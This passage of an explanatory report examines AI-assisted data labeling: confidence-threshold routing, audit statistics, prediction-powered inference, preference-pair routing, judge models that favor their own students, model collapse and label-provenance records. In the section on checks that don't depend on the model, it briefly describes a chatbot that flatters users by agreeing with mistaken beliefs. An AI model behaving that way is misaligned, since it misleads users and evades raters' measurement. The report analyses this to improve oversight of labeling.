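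The 97% is an average, and the labels just above the threshold are usually less accurate. For example, the model might be 99% accurate on 6,000 of the accepted items but 85% accurate on the 1,000 closest to the threshold, which would contain 150 of the 210 errors. If raters could label those 1,000 with 90% accuracy, sending the items to them would remove 50 errors for about $1,000, or $20 each. The experts remove 125 errors that raters would have made on the hardest items, for an extra $7,000, or $56 each. This project should consider raising its threshold for automatic acceptance before it pays for more experts.

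The bill also leaves out some costs. The model has to label the other 3,000 items to get its confidence scores, which adds $30. Setting the threshold with 500 blind expert labels would add $7,500. A project can spread that $7,500 over many batches if the model and the items stay much the same, but for a single batch it nearly doubles the price.

### Auditing labels that nobody saw

The project team doesn't know that the accepted labels contain 210 errors. To estimate the number, the team can have experts label a random 300 of the 7,000 items without seeing the existing labels.

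If the experts find 9 errors, the estimated error rate is 3%, or 210 errors in total. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%, or roughly 110 to 390 errors. Even if the accuracy of the other two groups were known exactly, the accuracy of the whole batch could be anywhere from 92.8% to 95.6%. Narrowing the interval to about one percentage point either way would require auditing around 1,000 items, at a cost of $15,000. If the experts found no errors among the 300, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 70 errors.

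The audit also counts the auditors' own mistakes as model errors. If experts mislabel 1% of these easy items, a true error rate of 3% will look like almost 4%. A second expert should therefore judge each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the model. In a sample of 300, this adds only about a dozen judgments.

An audit must include labels the model was confident about. The satellite study's rule of showing people the uncertain images saves money, but it can't show how often the model is wrong when it is confident. Beck's dissertation recommends that people check at least a subset of automated labels.

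### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes a buyer needs an accurate overall figure more than accurate individual labels, such as the share of comments that are toxic or how often people prefer one chatbot to another. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate such figures by combining many model labels with a few human ones. The method's confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model, but a more accurate model makes them narrower.

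For an average or a share, the estimate is:

λ × (model's average on the unlabeled items) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the labeled items

Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments, and experts label a random 300 of them blind. The model labels 30% of the other 9,700 as toxic. Of the 300, it labels 96 (32%) as toxic, and the experts label 78 (26%) as toxic. With λ set to 1, the estimated share of toxic comments is 30% plus a correction of −6 points (26% − 32%), or 24%.

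The experts' labels alone would give 26%, but the model's labels suggest that the sample had, by chance, a slightly higher share of toxic comments than the rest. The model's labels also make the estimate more precise. If the model wrongly calls 24 of the 300 comments toxic and misses 6 toxic ones, the margin of error is about 3.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the experts' labels alone. Matching that precision without the model would take about 560 expert labels.

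*Prediction-powered inference* gains little from a poor model, but λ limits how much that model can worsen the estimate. At λ = 0, the formula uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a follow-up that applies the method to evaluation metrics, explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

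The method corrects the total but leaves the individual labels unchanged. The model wrongly called 24 comments in the sample toxic, so many similar errors remain among the other 9,700. The method also needs human labels for a random sample of items. If a project instead used the hard items it had sent to experts, it would overestimate the model's error rate on the rest.

### Routing preference pairs

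Preference data is a natural candidate for routing because many pairs contain one obviously better answer. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start by having a language model label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels. They rank the pairs by how far the reward model scores the recorded winner ahead of the loser:

- Where the winner is far ahead, the reward model strongly agrees with the label, and the pair goes into the next round of training.
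- Where the recorded winner is far behind, they assume that the language model chose the wrong answer, and swap the winner and loser without asking anyone.
- People label pairs from the region between, starting near the pairs that were swapped, where errors are most common.

They then retrain the reward model and repeat the process. On two public datasets, this matched the quality of full human labeling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained on this data for later tasks did better than models trained on the fully human-labeled data.

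People check less than 0.1% of the data in the region where the reward model is confident. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that would be fewer than 100 pairs. This is enough to notice that the language model has badly misunderstood the instructions, but not to measure a low error rate. With 3 errors in 100 pairs, the true rate could be from 1% to 8.5%. Swapping labels can also introduce errors when a pair is a real exception to the usual pattern. For example, if longer answers usually win, the reward model may reverse a correct label that favored a short one.

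*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes routing on a much larger scale, with 40 million preference pairs. In the first stage, people verified some pairs, and language models labeled others using similar human-labeled pairs as examples. Whenever the reward model got a human-verified pair wrong, software found up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label. This stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds.

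The second stage used no human labelers. If the reward model gave the recorded winner more than a 50% chance of being better, the pair kept its label without another check by the language models. Since there are only two answers, a pair meets that threshold even if the reward model rates the recorded winner only slightly higher. A separate filter used a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs.

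The human labels seem to have been worth the cost. In a test of one round, adding pairs that language models had selected on their own raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs selected by humans raised it by 2.3. In another test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while labels from people who followed the full procedure, with help from search engines and language models, raised it by 3.2. The developers call this "human annotation" even though language models helped, because a person made the final judgment.

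### Confident errors, drift and a diet of hard cases

The most dangerous errors are those that several models make confidently, because the models agree and the items aren't sent to a person. A random audit can find these errors but may miss rare kinds. If 70 of the 210 hidden errors come from one misunderstanding, an audit of 300 items has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 70. If only 14 do, the chance is about 45%. Auditors should therefore group the errors they find by cause and search the accepted labels for more of the same kind, even if the overall error rate looks acceptable.

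Thresholds also go out of date when the mix of items changes. Suppose 90% of the accepted items are in English, where the model is 98% accurate, and 10% are in Spanish, where it is 88% accurate. Overall accuracy is 97%. If Spanish rises to 40% of the accepted items, accuracy falls to 94% with the same model and threshold, and 7,000 labels contain 420 errors instead of 210.

A new model can cause the same problem if it is more confident without being more accurate. A sudden rise in the share of items above the threshold is a warning sign, although the new model may just be better. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of drift by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs. That is reassuring for a project that evaluates new chatbots, but the test didn't cover a new judge model, language or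 topic. A project needs new blind labels after changes like these.

Routing may also affect the experts' judgment. Suppose 5% of all comments break a platform's rules, but half of the comments escalated to experts do. Suppose also that a phrase is four times as common in comments that break the rules as in those that don't. The phrase then raises the chance of a violation from 50% to 80% among escalated comments, but only from 5% to 17% among all comments. An expert who has spent weeks on escalated comments may treat the phrase as proof of a violation everywhere, including in an audit.

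One remedy is to mix the audit items into the experts' normal queue without marking them. In the batch of 10,000, adding the 300 audit items to the 500 escalated ones would make ordinary items 37.5% of the queue. Experts would keep seeing typical cases, and they couldn't tell which of their labels would be used to check the model. The project should still tell them roughly how common violations are in the full batch, because violations are far more common even in the mixed queue.

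## What model-shaped labels do to the models trained on them

Audits count wrong labels, but two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can produce very different models. Scattered errors largely cancel out in training, but a model learns errors that follow a pattern. Labels that start as one model's suggestions tend to repeat that model's errors, which can then reach the next model through demonstrations, reward models and test sets.

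### Shared errors and scattered errors

Suppose five raters each mark 1,000 comments as hostile or friendly. They work blind, and each is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. That leaves about 58 wrong labels, spread across all kinds of comments.

Now suppose the raters see a model's pre-labels. The model is right about 900 comments, but the other 100 are sarcastic and it calls every one of them friendly. If each rater accepts a wrong pre-label with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong on 68% of the sarcastic comments:

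10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If the raters leave the correct pre-labels alone, the assisted dataset has 68 errors. Its accuracy is 93.2%, only a point below the blind dataset's, but most of its sarcastic comments have the wrong label. A classifier learns to predict the most common label among similar comments, so one trained on the assisted dataset learns to label sarcastic comments as friendly, and ten times as much data collected the same way would only make it more confident in that label.

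The example exaggerates the contrast, because blind raters would probably find sarcasm harder too. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that models are robust to random errors but not to human ones, which correlate with the text and so contain patterns a model can learn. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) warns against drawing conclusions from experiments that use only uniform random errors. Still, blind raters are less likely to make the same mistakes.

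Taking a vote among models may not help. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, three models labeled opinions on abortion, and all three underestimated the share of opposing opinions by 24 to 40 percentage points. They chose "neutral" too often, so a majority vote would have repeated the error. None of the four prompting methods in the study fixed the labeling errors in all three models.

Some shared errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on graded preferences and found that shifting all the grades in the same direction barely affected it, because it learned new cutoffs between grades. Random errors made it steadily worse. Pre-filled ratings that are one point too high for every answer may therefore be harmless, but if they are one point too high only for long answers, the reward model learns to favor length.

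### Repeated mistakes in demonstrations

An error that an editor misses becomes a training target, but isolated mistakes may matter less than what the demonstrations have in common. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, researchers fine-tuned a model on 50 worked math solutions from a reasoning model. The fine-tuned model solved 21.2% of a set of competition problems when the solutions had wrong final answers, about the same as the 19.3% it solved when they were correct.

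The researchers suggest that the wrong solutions still contained sound intermediate steps. Errors in assorted math problems also have little in common, so they are unlikely to teach a single wrong rule. But if a model recommends ibuprofen in every draft for users on warfarin, and editors miss most of these errors, most of the demonstrations will repeat the same recommendation, and a model trained on them could learn it.

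### Reward models that learn a style

A reward model can learn the drafting model's style along with raters' preferences. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally good answers, where one answer in each pair has the drafting model's style. Raters working blind would choose it half the time. The form comes with a pre-filled choice that favors the style in 80% of pairs, and raters adopt that choice 60% of the time. They then choose the familiar style in 68% of pairs:

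0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.68

To fit these choices, the reward model has to score the style about 0.75 points higher, since ln(0.68 / 0.32) ≈ 0.75. If an answer in another style is half a point better, blind raters would prefer it 62% of the time, but the reward model scores it a quarter of a point lower. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward the favored style.

Edited answers can have a similar effect. When a rater improves a draft, the original and the edited version share a style, so the reward model learns little about style from comparing them. But if one model writes all the drafts and the rejected answers come from other models, the preferred answer always has the drafting model's style. Using several models to write the drafts would weaken this pattern.

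Some reward models are much less biased toward style than others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results on a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. An earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 80% of the time under normal conditions and 54% under the hardest ones, where style favors the wrong answer. Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 95% and 86.5%. Its training data combined human checks with filtering by models, so these scores don't show which of the two reduced the bias.

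### Judges that favor related models

Developers often use a language model instead of people to grade test answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such judges favor models trained on the judges' own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

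Their leakage score compares a student's win rate from its own teacher with its average win rate from both teachers in the comparison. If its own teacher gives it 60% and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the 60% is 20% above that average. The score is the mean of this excess for the two students.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a larger student from another model family. The score shows that two judges disagree in favor of their own students, but not which judge is wrong. The score for GPT-4o and Llama may be near zero because they favor similar answers, in which case a judge from another company isn't necessarily neutral.

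The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini.

| The model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Was the judge itself | 23.6% |
| Had trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Belonged to the same family and series | 8.9% |
| Belonged to the same family but a different series | 2.8% |

Mixing in human-written answers reduced the leakage, but the researchers found no share of model-written data below which it clearly disappeared. The judges were poor at recognizing their own students' answers. But a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had learned recognizable patterns. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

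Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when students learned from a model's preferences between answers rather than from its answers. This suggests that drafts pass on more of a model's habits than pre-filled preferences do, but the comparison covers only one pair of teachers.

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect on public leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which they class as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on people's votes. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three models.

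People didn't edit the training answers in these experiments, so it is unknown how far editing would reduce the leakage. Human test labels can also inflate a model's score if the raters have seen its suggestions, as happened with GPT-4 in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

### The dispute over model collapse

"Model collapse" usually means that models get steadily worse when they train on earlier models' output. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of the term across 28 papers. Some papers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit. Two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same graph.

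The effect of training on model data depends heavily on whether that data replaces human data or is added to it. Suppose people take n measurements, and v is the variance of the random error in their average. A model generates n new measurements around that average, and the next model learns only from those. Each round adds another v to the variance, so after t rounds it is t × v.

If each model instead learns from all the data so far, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the total. Its random error adds v/k² to the variance, which therefore has a limit:

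v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) < v × π²/6 ≈ 1.64v

After 100 rounds, the typical error (the square root of the variance) is 10 times the original with replacement but 1.28 times with accumulation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that accumulation keeps the error bounded for linear models. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after the limit above.

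Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume developers delete all their old data. Even replacing the old data isn't always catastrophic. In one experiment they cite, a small language model was trained repeatedly on its own output, and its error leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They still take seriously the risk that models will lose rare data, such as the unusual suggestions that disappear from edited drafts.

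Their argument concerns pretraining on web data. Replacement is more plausible for labels, because a developer may discard old ones when its guidelines or model change. The calculation above also assumes that errors average out to zero, but shared errors don't.

Suppose the first model is trained on accurate human labels, and each later model is trained on the previous model's labels. Each model labels a share of comments toxic that is 0.5 percentage points lower than the share in its training labels. The table shows how far the toxic share has fallen after 20 rounds.

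| Training data in each round | Fall in toxic share |
|---|---|
| Newest model labels only | 10 points |
| 99% newest model labels, 1% fresh blind labels | 9 points |
| 75% newest model labels, 25% fresh blind labels | 1.5 points |
| All labels so far, in equal batches | 1.3 points |

Accumulation slows the drift but doesn't stop it, while a 25% quota of blind labels holds it at 1.5 points. The 2026 thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. In this example, 1% eventually stops the drift but barely helps in the first 20 rounds.

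### Comparisons where model data wins

Training on unaided human work can also produce worse models. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* compares sets of solutions to the same 50 math problems by fine-tuning the same model on each set and testing it on 256 competition problems.

| Solutions used for training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Written by people, in four versions | 3.9% to 5.5% |
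| Final human version, edited by a model | 7.8% and 10.0% |
| Written by a reasoning model | 19.3% |

The people were experienced problem solvers who documented their thinking in detail. Their revisions added false starts and simpler cases but didn't improve the results. The researchers suspect that the people's differing styles made it hard to learn from so few examples, while the model's solutions were more consistent. Consistency may therefore make a model's good methods easier to learn, though it also spreads the model's errors.

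The comparison wasn't quite even, because the reasoning model came from the same developer as the model being trained, and the researchers generated 512 solutions per problem before choosing a correct one. No one checked or edited the reasoning model's solutions, so the experiment doesn't test ordinary post-editing.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* addresses that question more directly. Its reward model gained 0.4 points from labels by unaided people, 1.1 from labels by people given model-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 from labels by people using search engines and language models. The same raters worked under all three arrangements, but on a different set of pairs in each. Before they started, models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of one another. Differences between the sets could therefore explain most of the gap between 0.4 and 1.1, but probably not most of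 the gap between 0.4 and 3.2.

Filtering by language models alone had barely helped, so these results suggest that people with good tools do better than people or models alone. However, the results come from one round of a developer's own project, and searching the web or running code may explain some of the gain.

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, compared model-only labels with human ones. Three language models voted on whether sentences from news articles used biased wording. The researchers then trained one small classifier on about 34,000 of these model-labeled sentences and another on about 3,000 human-labeled sentences. The scores below are correlations with human test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

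| Training labels | Test from the human-labeled dataset | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 human labels | 0.678 | 0.174 |
| 34,000 model labels | 0.662 | 0.205 |
| 3,000 model labels | 0.638 | 0.201 |

Classifiers trained on the human labels did better on sentences from the same dataset, while those trained on model labels did slightly better on the separate test, where every classifier did poorly. The classifier trained on all the model labels also beat the vote of the three models that labeled its training data (0.639), perhaps because some of their mistakes were scattered and averaged out.

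The classifier trained on model labels was less stable, though, when tested by replacing one minority group in a sentence with another, which shouldn't change whether the wording is biased. It passed this test 85.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the classifier trained on human labels. Each result comes from a single training run, and the two datasets contain different sentences, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

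People can also write the prompts while a model writes the answers. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) compares datasets of equal size whose answers came from the same model. Training on real users' prompts produced a better model than training on synthetic ones.

### Checks that don't depend on the model

A developer can judge training data by the results it produces, whether a person or a model made it. This check doesn't work for the labels used to measure those results, because a model's influence on them can look like progress.

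Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 test answers flatter users by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Raters who see no pre-label would catch 80 of them, but raters whose form has "no problem" already selected catch 40, so the developer measures a rate of 4%. The next version flatters users just as often, but raters have come to trust the pre-label and catch only 20. The measured rate falls to 2%, although raters without the pre-label would have found 8% both times.

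Li and colleagues also needed human judgments to measure the bias of an automatic judge and to see which methods reduced it. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer more often than it wrongly chose the other one, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points. A prompt meant to reduce the bias didn't help, but adjusting the judge with a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3 points.

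Tools that improve training labels can make human-verified test sets less reliable. Skywork selects its best reward model by testing candidates on human-verified pairs, but raters may consult leading language models when verifying those pairs. If raters accept a false claim from a language model, the test will count a reward model's preference for that claim as correct. A developer can let raters use language models for training labels and still collect a smaller test set from raters who see no model output.

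### Terms that bar training competitors

Model providers commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to develop competing models. This matters for vendors because many of their clients compete with those providers.

Suppose a vendor drafts answers with company A's model, has raters edit them, and sells them to company B, which is developing a rival model. If the raters change one word in 18, the answers are probably still A's output. The vendor may have broken its agreement with A, and it may also have promised B the right to train on the data.

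It is less clear whether a vendor can use pre-filled ratings and critiques, since the finished dataset may contain none of the model's words. That depends on whether the model provider's terms restrict only the use of output or any use of the service to build a competitor. A rater who secretly uses a chatbot adds another risk, because the vendor won't know which company's terms apply.

A vendor can draft labels with the client's own model, since the client can give permission. But those drafts are likely to contain the habits the client wants people to catch. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, may be more independent of the client's model, if its license allows this use. The vendor has to check the license for the exact version because conditions can change between releases.

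Buying or downloading an existing dataset doesn't remove the contractual risk. Skywork used public preference data only where licenses and terms of use permitted it, but a dataset's license may not establish whether its creator had the right to offer another company's model output for training. For a test set, blind labels avoid both this risk and the bias toward related models.

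## Recording whether a label is human, model-assisted or model-generated

A developer that needs blind labels for a test set must be able to find them in the data it buys. A single field marked "human" won't help, because vendors can reasonably interpret "human" in several ways.

Suppose a vendor delivers 10,000 labels. Raters produced 1,000 without seeing any model output and 2,500 after seeing a model's suggestion. They also edited 1,500 model drafts and approved 3,000 model labels unchanged. Software accepted the other 2,000 automatically, and experts audited a random sample from 1,800 of those. The dataset is 80% human if "human" means that a person submitted the label, but only 10% human if it means that the rater saw no model output. A vendor that counts audited batches as "human-verified" could claim 98%.

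### Six grades instead of one field

A graded scheme would let the buyer see all of these groups:

| Grade | What happened | Labels in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Blind human label | The rater answered without seeing any model output about the label | 1,000 |
| Human label after a suggestion | The rater saw a model's suggestion, then entered an answer | 2,500 |
| Edited draft | A model wrote the text and a person changed it | 1,500 |
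| Accepted model label | A person approved the model's label unchanged | 3,000 |
| Auto-accepted with audit | No person saw this label, but experts checked a random sample from its batch | 1,800 |
| Model only | No person checked the label or a sample from its batch | 200 |

Software should assign the grade based on what happens on the rater's screen, since nobody can observe how carefully she thought. If the form opens with "helpful" selected and she confirms it, the grade is "accepted model label." If she changes it, or fills in an empty form with the suggestion shown beside it, the grade is "human label after a suggestion." Critiques and search results chosen by a model also count as suggestions, but the record should specify the kind of help, because a verdict can influence a rater more than a quotation.

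A grade that indicates more human involvement doesn't guarantee less model influence or better accuracy. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, workers ticked every label themselves, but the suggestions changed many of their choices. A model label from a batch with a 3% error rate is more likely to be right than a label from a rater who sees no suggestions and makes mistakes on 10% of items.

Preference items need a more precise definition of "blind," because the rater usually compares two answers that models wrote. Her choice is blind if she sees no model's rating, critique or suggestion about which answer is better. Each part of the item also needs its own provenance grade, because a model may have written the prompt while a person chose between the answers unaided.

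For audited labels, the grade should come with the audit's results, such as "9 errors in 300", so that the buyer can estimate the error rate. The word "audited" alone could describe a check of only five items.

### One preference item, fully recorded

Take the pharmacist who preferred an answer that recommended ibuprofen to a user on warfarin, then replaced the drug with acetaminophen. Suppose the platform asked for her choice before it showed a judge model's suggestion. A complete record might look like this:

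| Field | Entry | How the vendor gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Item and guidelines | Item 0417, guidelines version 3.2 | Automatically |
| Models behind the answers | A: model M1, version of August 14; B: model M2, version of July 2 | Automatically |
| Model behind the suggestion | Judge J, version 5, prompt 12 | Automatically |
| Answers shown | 14:02:10, with A on the left | Automatically |
| First choice | 14:03:25: A is slightly better | Automatically |
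| Suggestion shown | 14:03:26: "A is much better" | Automatically |
| Final choice | 14:03:58: A is much better | Automatically |
| Edit | 14:04:50: "ibuprofen" became "acetaminophen"; both versions saved | Automatically |
| Reason for the edit | "Ibuprofen raises bleeding risk with warfarin" | Rater's statement |
| Rater | P-31, licensed pharmacist | Login, plus a license check |
| Outside help | None | Rater's statement |
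| Automatic check | Verifier V, version 2, flagged the changed drug name | Automatically |
| Adjudicator | P-19 compared both versions in random order, without seeing the flag, and chose the edited one | Automatically, plus a license check |
| Grades | First choice: blind. Final choice: after a suggestion. Edited answer: edited draft | Calculated from the events |

The two choices are worth storing separately. The pharmacist picked A both times, but she rated it "slightly better" before the suggestion and "much better" after it. A developer that trains on the strength of preferences could use her first rating and ignore the second.

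The record should also include the exact model version, because a provider may update a model without changing its public name. Saving the prompt and the raw output lets an auditor check later what the rater saw.

Even the automatic entries show only that the suggestion appeared at 14:03:26, not whether the pharmacist read it. Her login identifies an account but doesn't prove who was using it, and the platform can't detect whether she consulted a chatbot on her phone.

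The vendor also controls the log. To let the buyer detect later tampering, the vendor can send a daily hash, a short code computed from the log that changes if anyone alters an entry. The hash can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. A buyer that hosts the labeling platform itself relies less on the vendor, but still has to trust raters about what they do outside the platform.

### Why edit distance doesn't measure influence

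The edit rate would be simpler to store, but it is an unreliable measure of model influence. As with translations, a low rate can mean that the annotator checked the draft carefully and found nothing to change. An annotator who rewrites most of the text may still have taken the judgment from the draft, despite the high rate.

Suppose the draft says, "For an occasional headache, ibuprofen is a good choice." Four raters could handle it like this:

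| What the rater did | Edit rate (HTER) | The model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Approved it without reading it | 0% | Kept |
| Spent ten minutes checking the user's medicines, found no conflict and approved it | 0% | Kept, after a check |
| Changed it to "Sore head now and then? Just take some ibuprofen." | 100% | Kept |
| Changed "ibuprofen" to "acetaminophen" | 11% | Changed |

The third rater replaced nearly all of the wording but may never have considered another drug.

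The results of a blind control arm indicate the drafts' influence better than the edit rate does, so the project should attach them to the dataset. The edit rate is still worth keeping as a description of the text, especially alongside both versions of the answer.

### What existing documentation schemes cover

Several organizations have published ways to document datasets, but most of these methods describe the dataset as a whole and don't record what each rater saw.

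Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset come with written answers to a list of questions. Among other things relevant to labels, creators state who collected the data, how they paid those people, whether any values are inferred, for example through "model-based guesses," and whether they saved the "raw" data. For an edited answer, the raw data could mean the model's original draft. But no question covers what raters saw before they answered. The researchers also say that datasheets aren't meant for tracking provenance or proving what a dataset contains.

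Hugging Face, which hosts many public datasets, lets uploaders tag who or what created a dataset's annotations, with values such as "crowdsourced," "expert-generated" and "machine-generated." Uploaders can choose more than one value, but a dataset tagged both "expert-generated" and "machine-generated" might contain either model drafts that experts edited or half its labels from experts and half from a model.

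Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, describe an extension that covers labeling by people and machines. The extension's fields, listed in MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), include the annotation procedure, the platform, the raters' demographics and the software used for annotation. Another field gives the number of human labels per item. If three raters approve the same pre-label, a vendor could enter "3" in this field, even though the raters' answers may reflect only the model's judgment.

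The newer Croissant 1.1 can record much more detail. According to MLCommons (2026), it can trace how each dataset, file or individual record came about and which people or software were responsible. It uses PROV-O, a web standard that links pieces of data to activities and the agents that carried them out. The examples in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* include one set of labels from software and another from human annotators. None of the examples records what an annotator saw, but PROV-O can express this by stating that an activity used a piece of data. The pharmacist's final choice, for example, would be an activity that used the judge model's suggestion.

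The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its *Data Provenance Standards* in 2023. The standards cover eight areas, including source, legal rights, "generation method" and lineage. A vendor could describe pre-labeling under generation method, but none of the areas specifically covers what raters saw. The standards body OASIS Open has since set up a committee, with chairs from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, to develop the standards further.

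ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for machine learning, includes guidance on organizing labeling work. A process standard like this can help a buyer judge a vendor's procedures, but the vendor's compliance doesn't show how a particular label was produced.

| Scheme | Who or what made the label | What the rater saw first | Finest level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Written description | No question | Dataset |
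| Hugging Face tag | Broad categories | No category | Dataset |
| Croissant's responsible-AI extension | Text fields for people and software | Only if the author describes it | Mostly the dataset |
| Croissant 1.1 | Linked person or software | Possible, but not in the examples | Single value |
| Data & Trust Alliance | Generation method and lineage | No separate area | Dataset |

The *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a tool for researchers who submit datasets to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, has the closest thing to a direct question about whether people or models produced the labels. Researchers should name the human and synthetic contributors to each step and, if a language model labeled the data first and people then reviewed it, describe that interaction. They answer in free text, so one team could give acceptance rates while another writes "reviewed by experts."

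Researchers have been slow to fill in these fields. NeurIPS reports that use of the responsible-AI extension "remained minimal" in its 2025 datasets track, which received 1,995 submissions. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that this information is now mandatory and that reviewers will see a flag if it's missing. MLCommons says that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, but that figure doesn't show how many have good labeling records. According to NeurIPS (2026), the main hosting platforms automatically fill in only Croissant's core fields, and authors have to add the others.

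Software can also record this information incorrectly. MIT's *RAI Metadata*, a guide to a tool that writes Croissant files, explains that the responsible-AI extension has no term for synthetic data, so the tool adds one. An earlier version of the tool read "false" in quotation marks as true, so it could list synthetic content in a file when the author had said there was none.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

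Vendors' contracts can require records for every label, but the main disclosure laws ask for much less.

California's AB 2013 became law on September 28, 2024, and took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the text. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train any generative AI system released to Californians since the start of 2022. They must update the summary before each substantial modification, which can include fine-tuning. The law counts testing and validation as training, so it also covers test labels.

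The summary has twelve required elements. One, for labeled datasets, is "the types of labels used." A developer could answer "written answers and preference choices" without disclosing who or what made the labels. Another is whether development used synthetic data generation, which a developer could answer with just yes or no. After working with product teams, Gebru and colleagues reworded their own questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

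The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. It's unclear whether this definition covers a draft that a pharmacist corrects, and it seems even less likely to cover a pre-filled rating. The law has no enforcement clause of its own. It exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely for flying aircraft, and national-security systems available only to federal agencies.

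The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. Providers must fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), released on July 24 of that year, before putting a model on the EU market.

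The template covers synthetic data, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists alongside public datasets, private datasets, scraped data and user data. None of these categories clearly fits an answer that a model drafted and a person edited. A developer that buys 100,000 such answers from a vendor could plausibly call them a private dataset, synthetic data or both. Under a draft of the template, providers would have named the model behind their own synthetic data, according to Mondaq. The name would help a buyer look for shared patterns in the model's output, but wouldn't show whether people had checked that output.

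The summary also covers so much data that human labels can go unnoticed in it. Apertus (2026), the summary for an open model, reports about 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text and ticks a box for "more than 10 trillion." If those 100,000 edited answers average 400 tokens each, they total 40 million tokens, or about 0.0002% of the text, but they could still have a large effect on how the model answers users. This lack of detail is partly deliberate. The AI Office (2025), which oversees these rules, said in a presentation on the template that the summary should be comprehensive in scope "rather than technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets.

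The EU's documentation form for model developers covers labeling more directly. It is part of the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on July 10, 2025. The Open Data Institute (ODI) in London reports that the final version requires developers to discuss data annotation and synthetic data practices. The ODI welcomed the change but wanted more information about the labor involved.

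The form is for regulators and companies that build on a model, so a developer can complete it without disclosing anything to the public. The code is voluntary, as The Decoder notes, and its transparency measures don't apply to open-source models that meet certain conditions, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A completed form also wouldn't replace a vendor's records, because a general account of annotation practices doesn't identify which 1,000 of a buyer's 10,000 labels are blind.

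### Auditing a delivered dataset

A buyer can check a vendor's claims by asking for logs, relabeling a sample blind and comparing the results. The contract should give the buyer the right to do this, define the grades, and specify what happens if the labels don't match them. The buyer should choose the sample after delivery so that the vendor can't prepare those items specially.

Suppose a buyer pays $100,000 for 100,000 labels marking whether a chatbot's answer contains a factual error. The vendor says all of them are blind.

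1. The buyer draws 400 random items and asks for their full records, along with a log of every model call the vendor made for the project.
2. Raters with similar skills label the 400 items blind, using the same guidelines, on computers where they can't open a chatbot.
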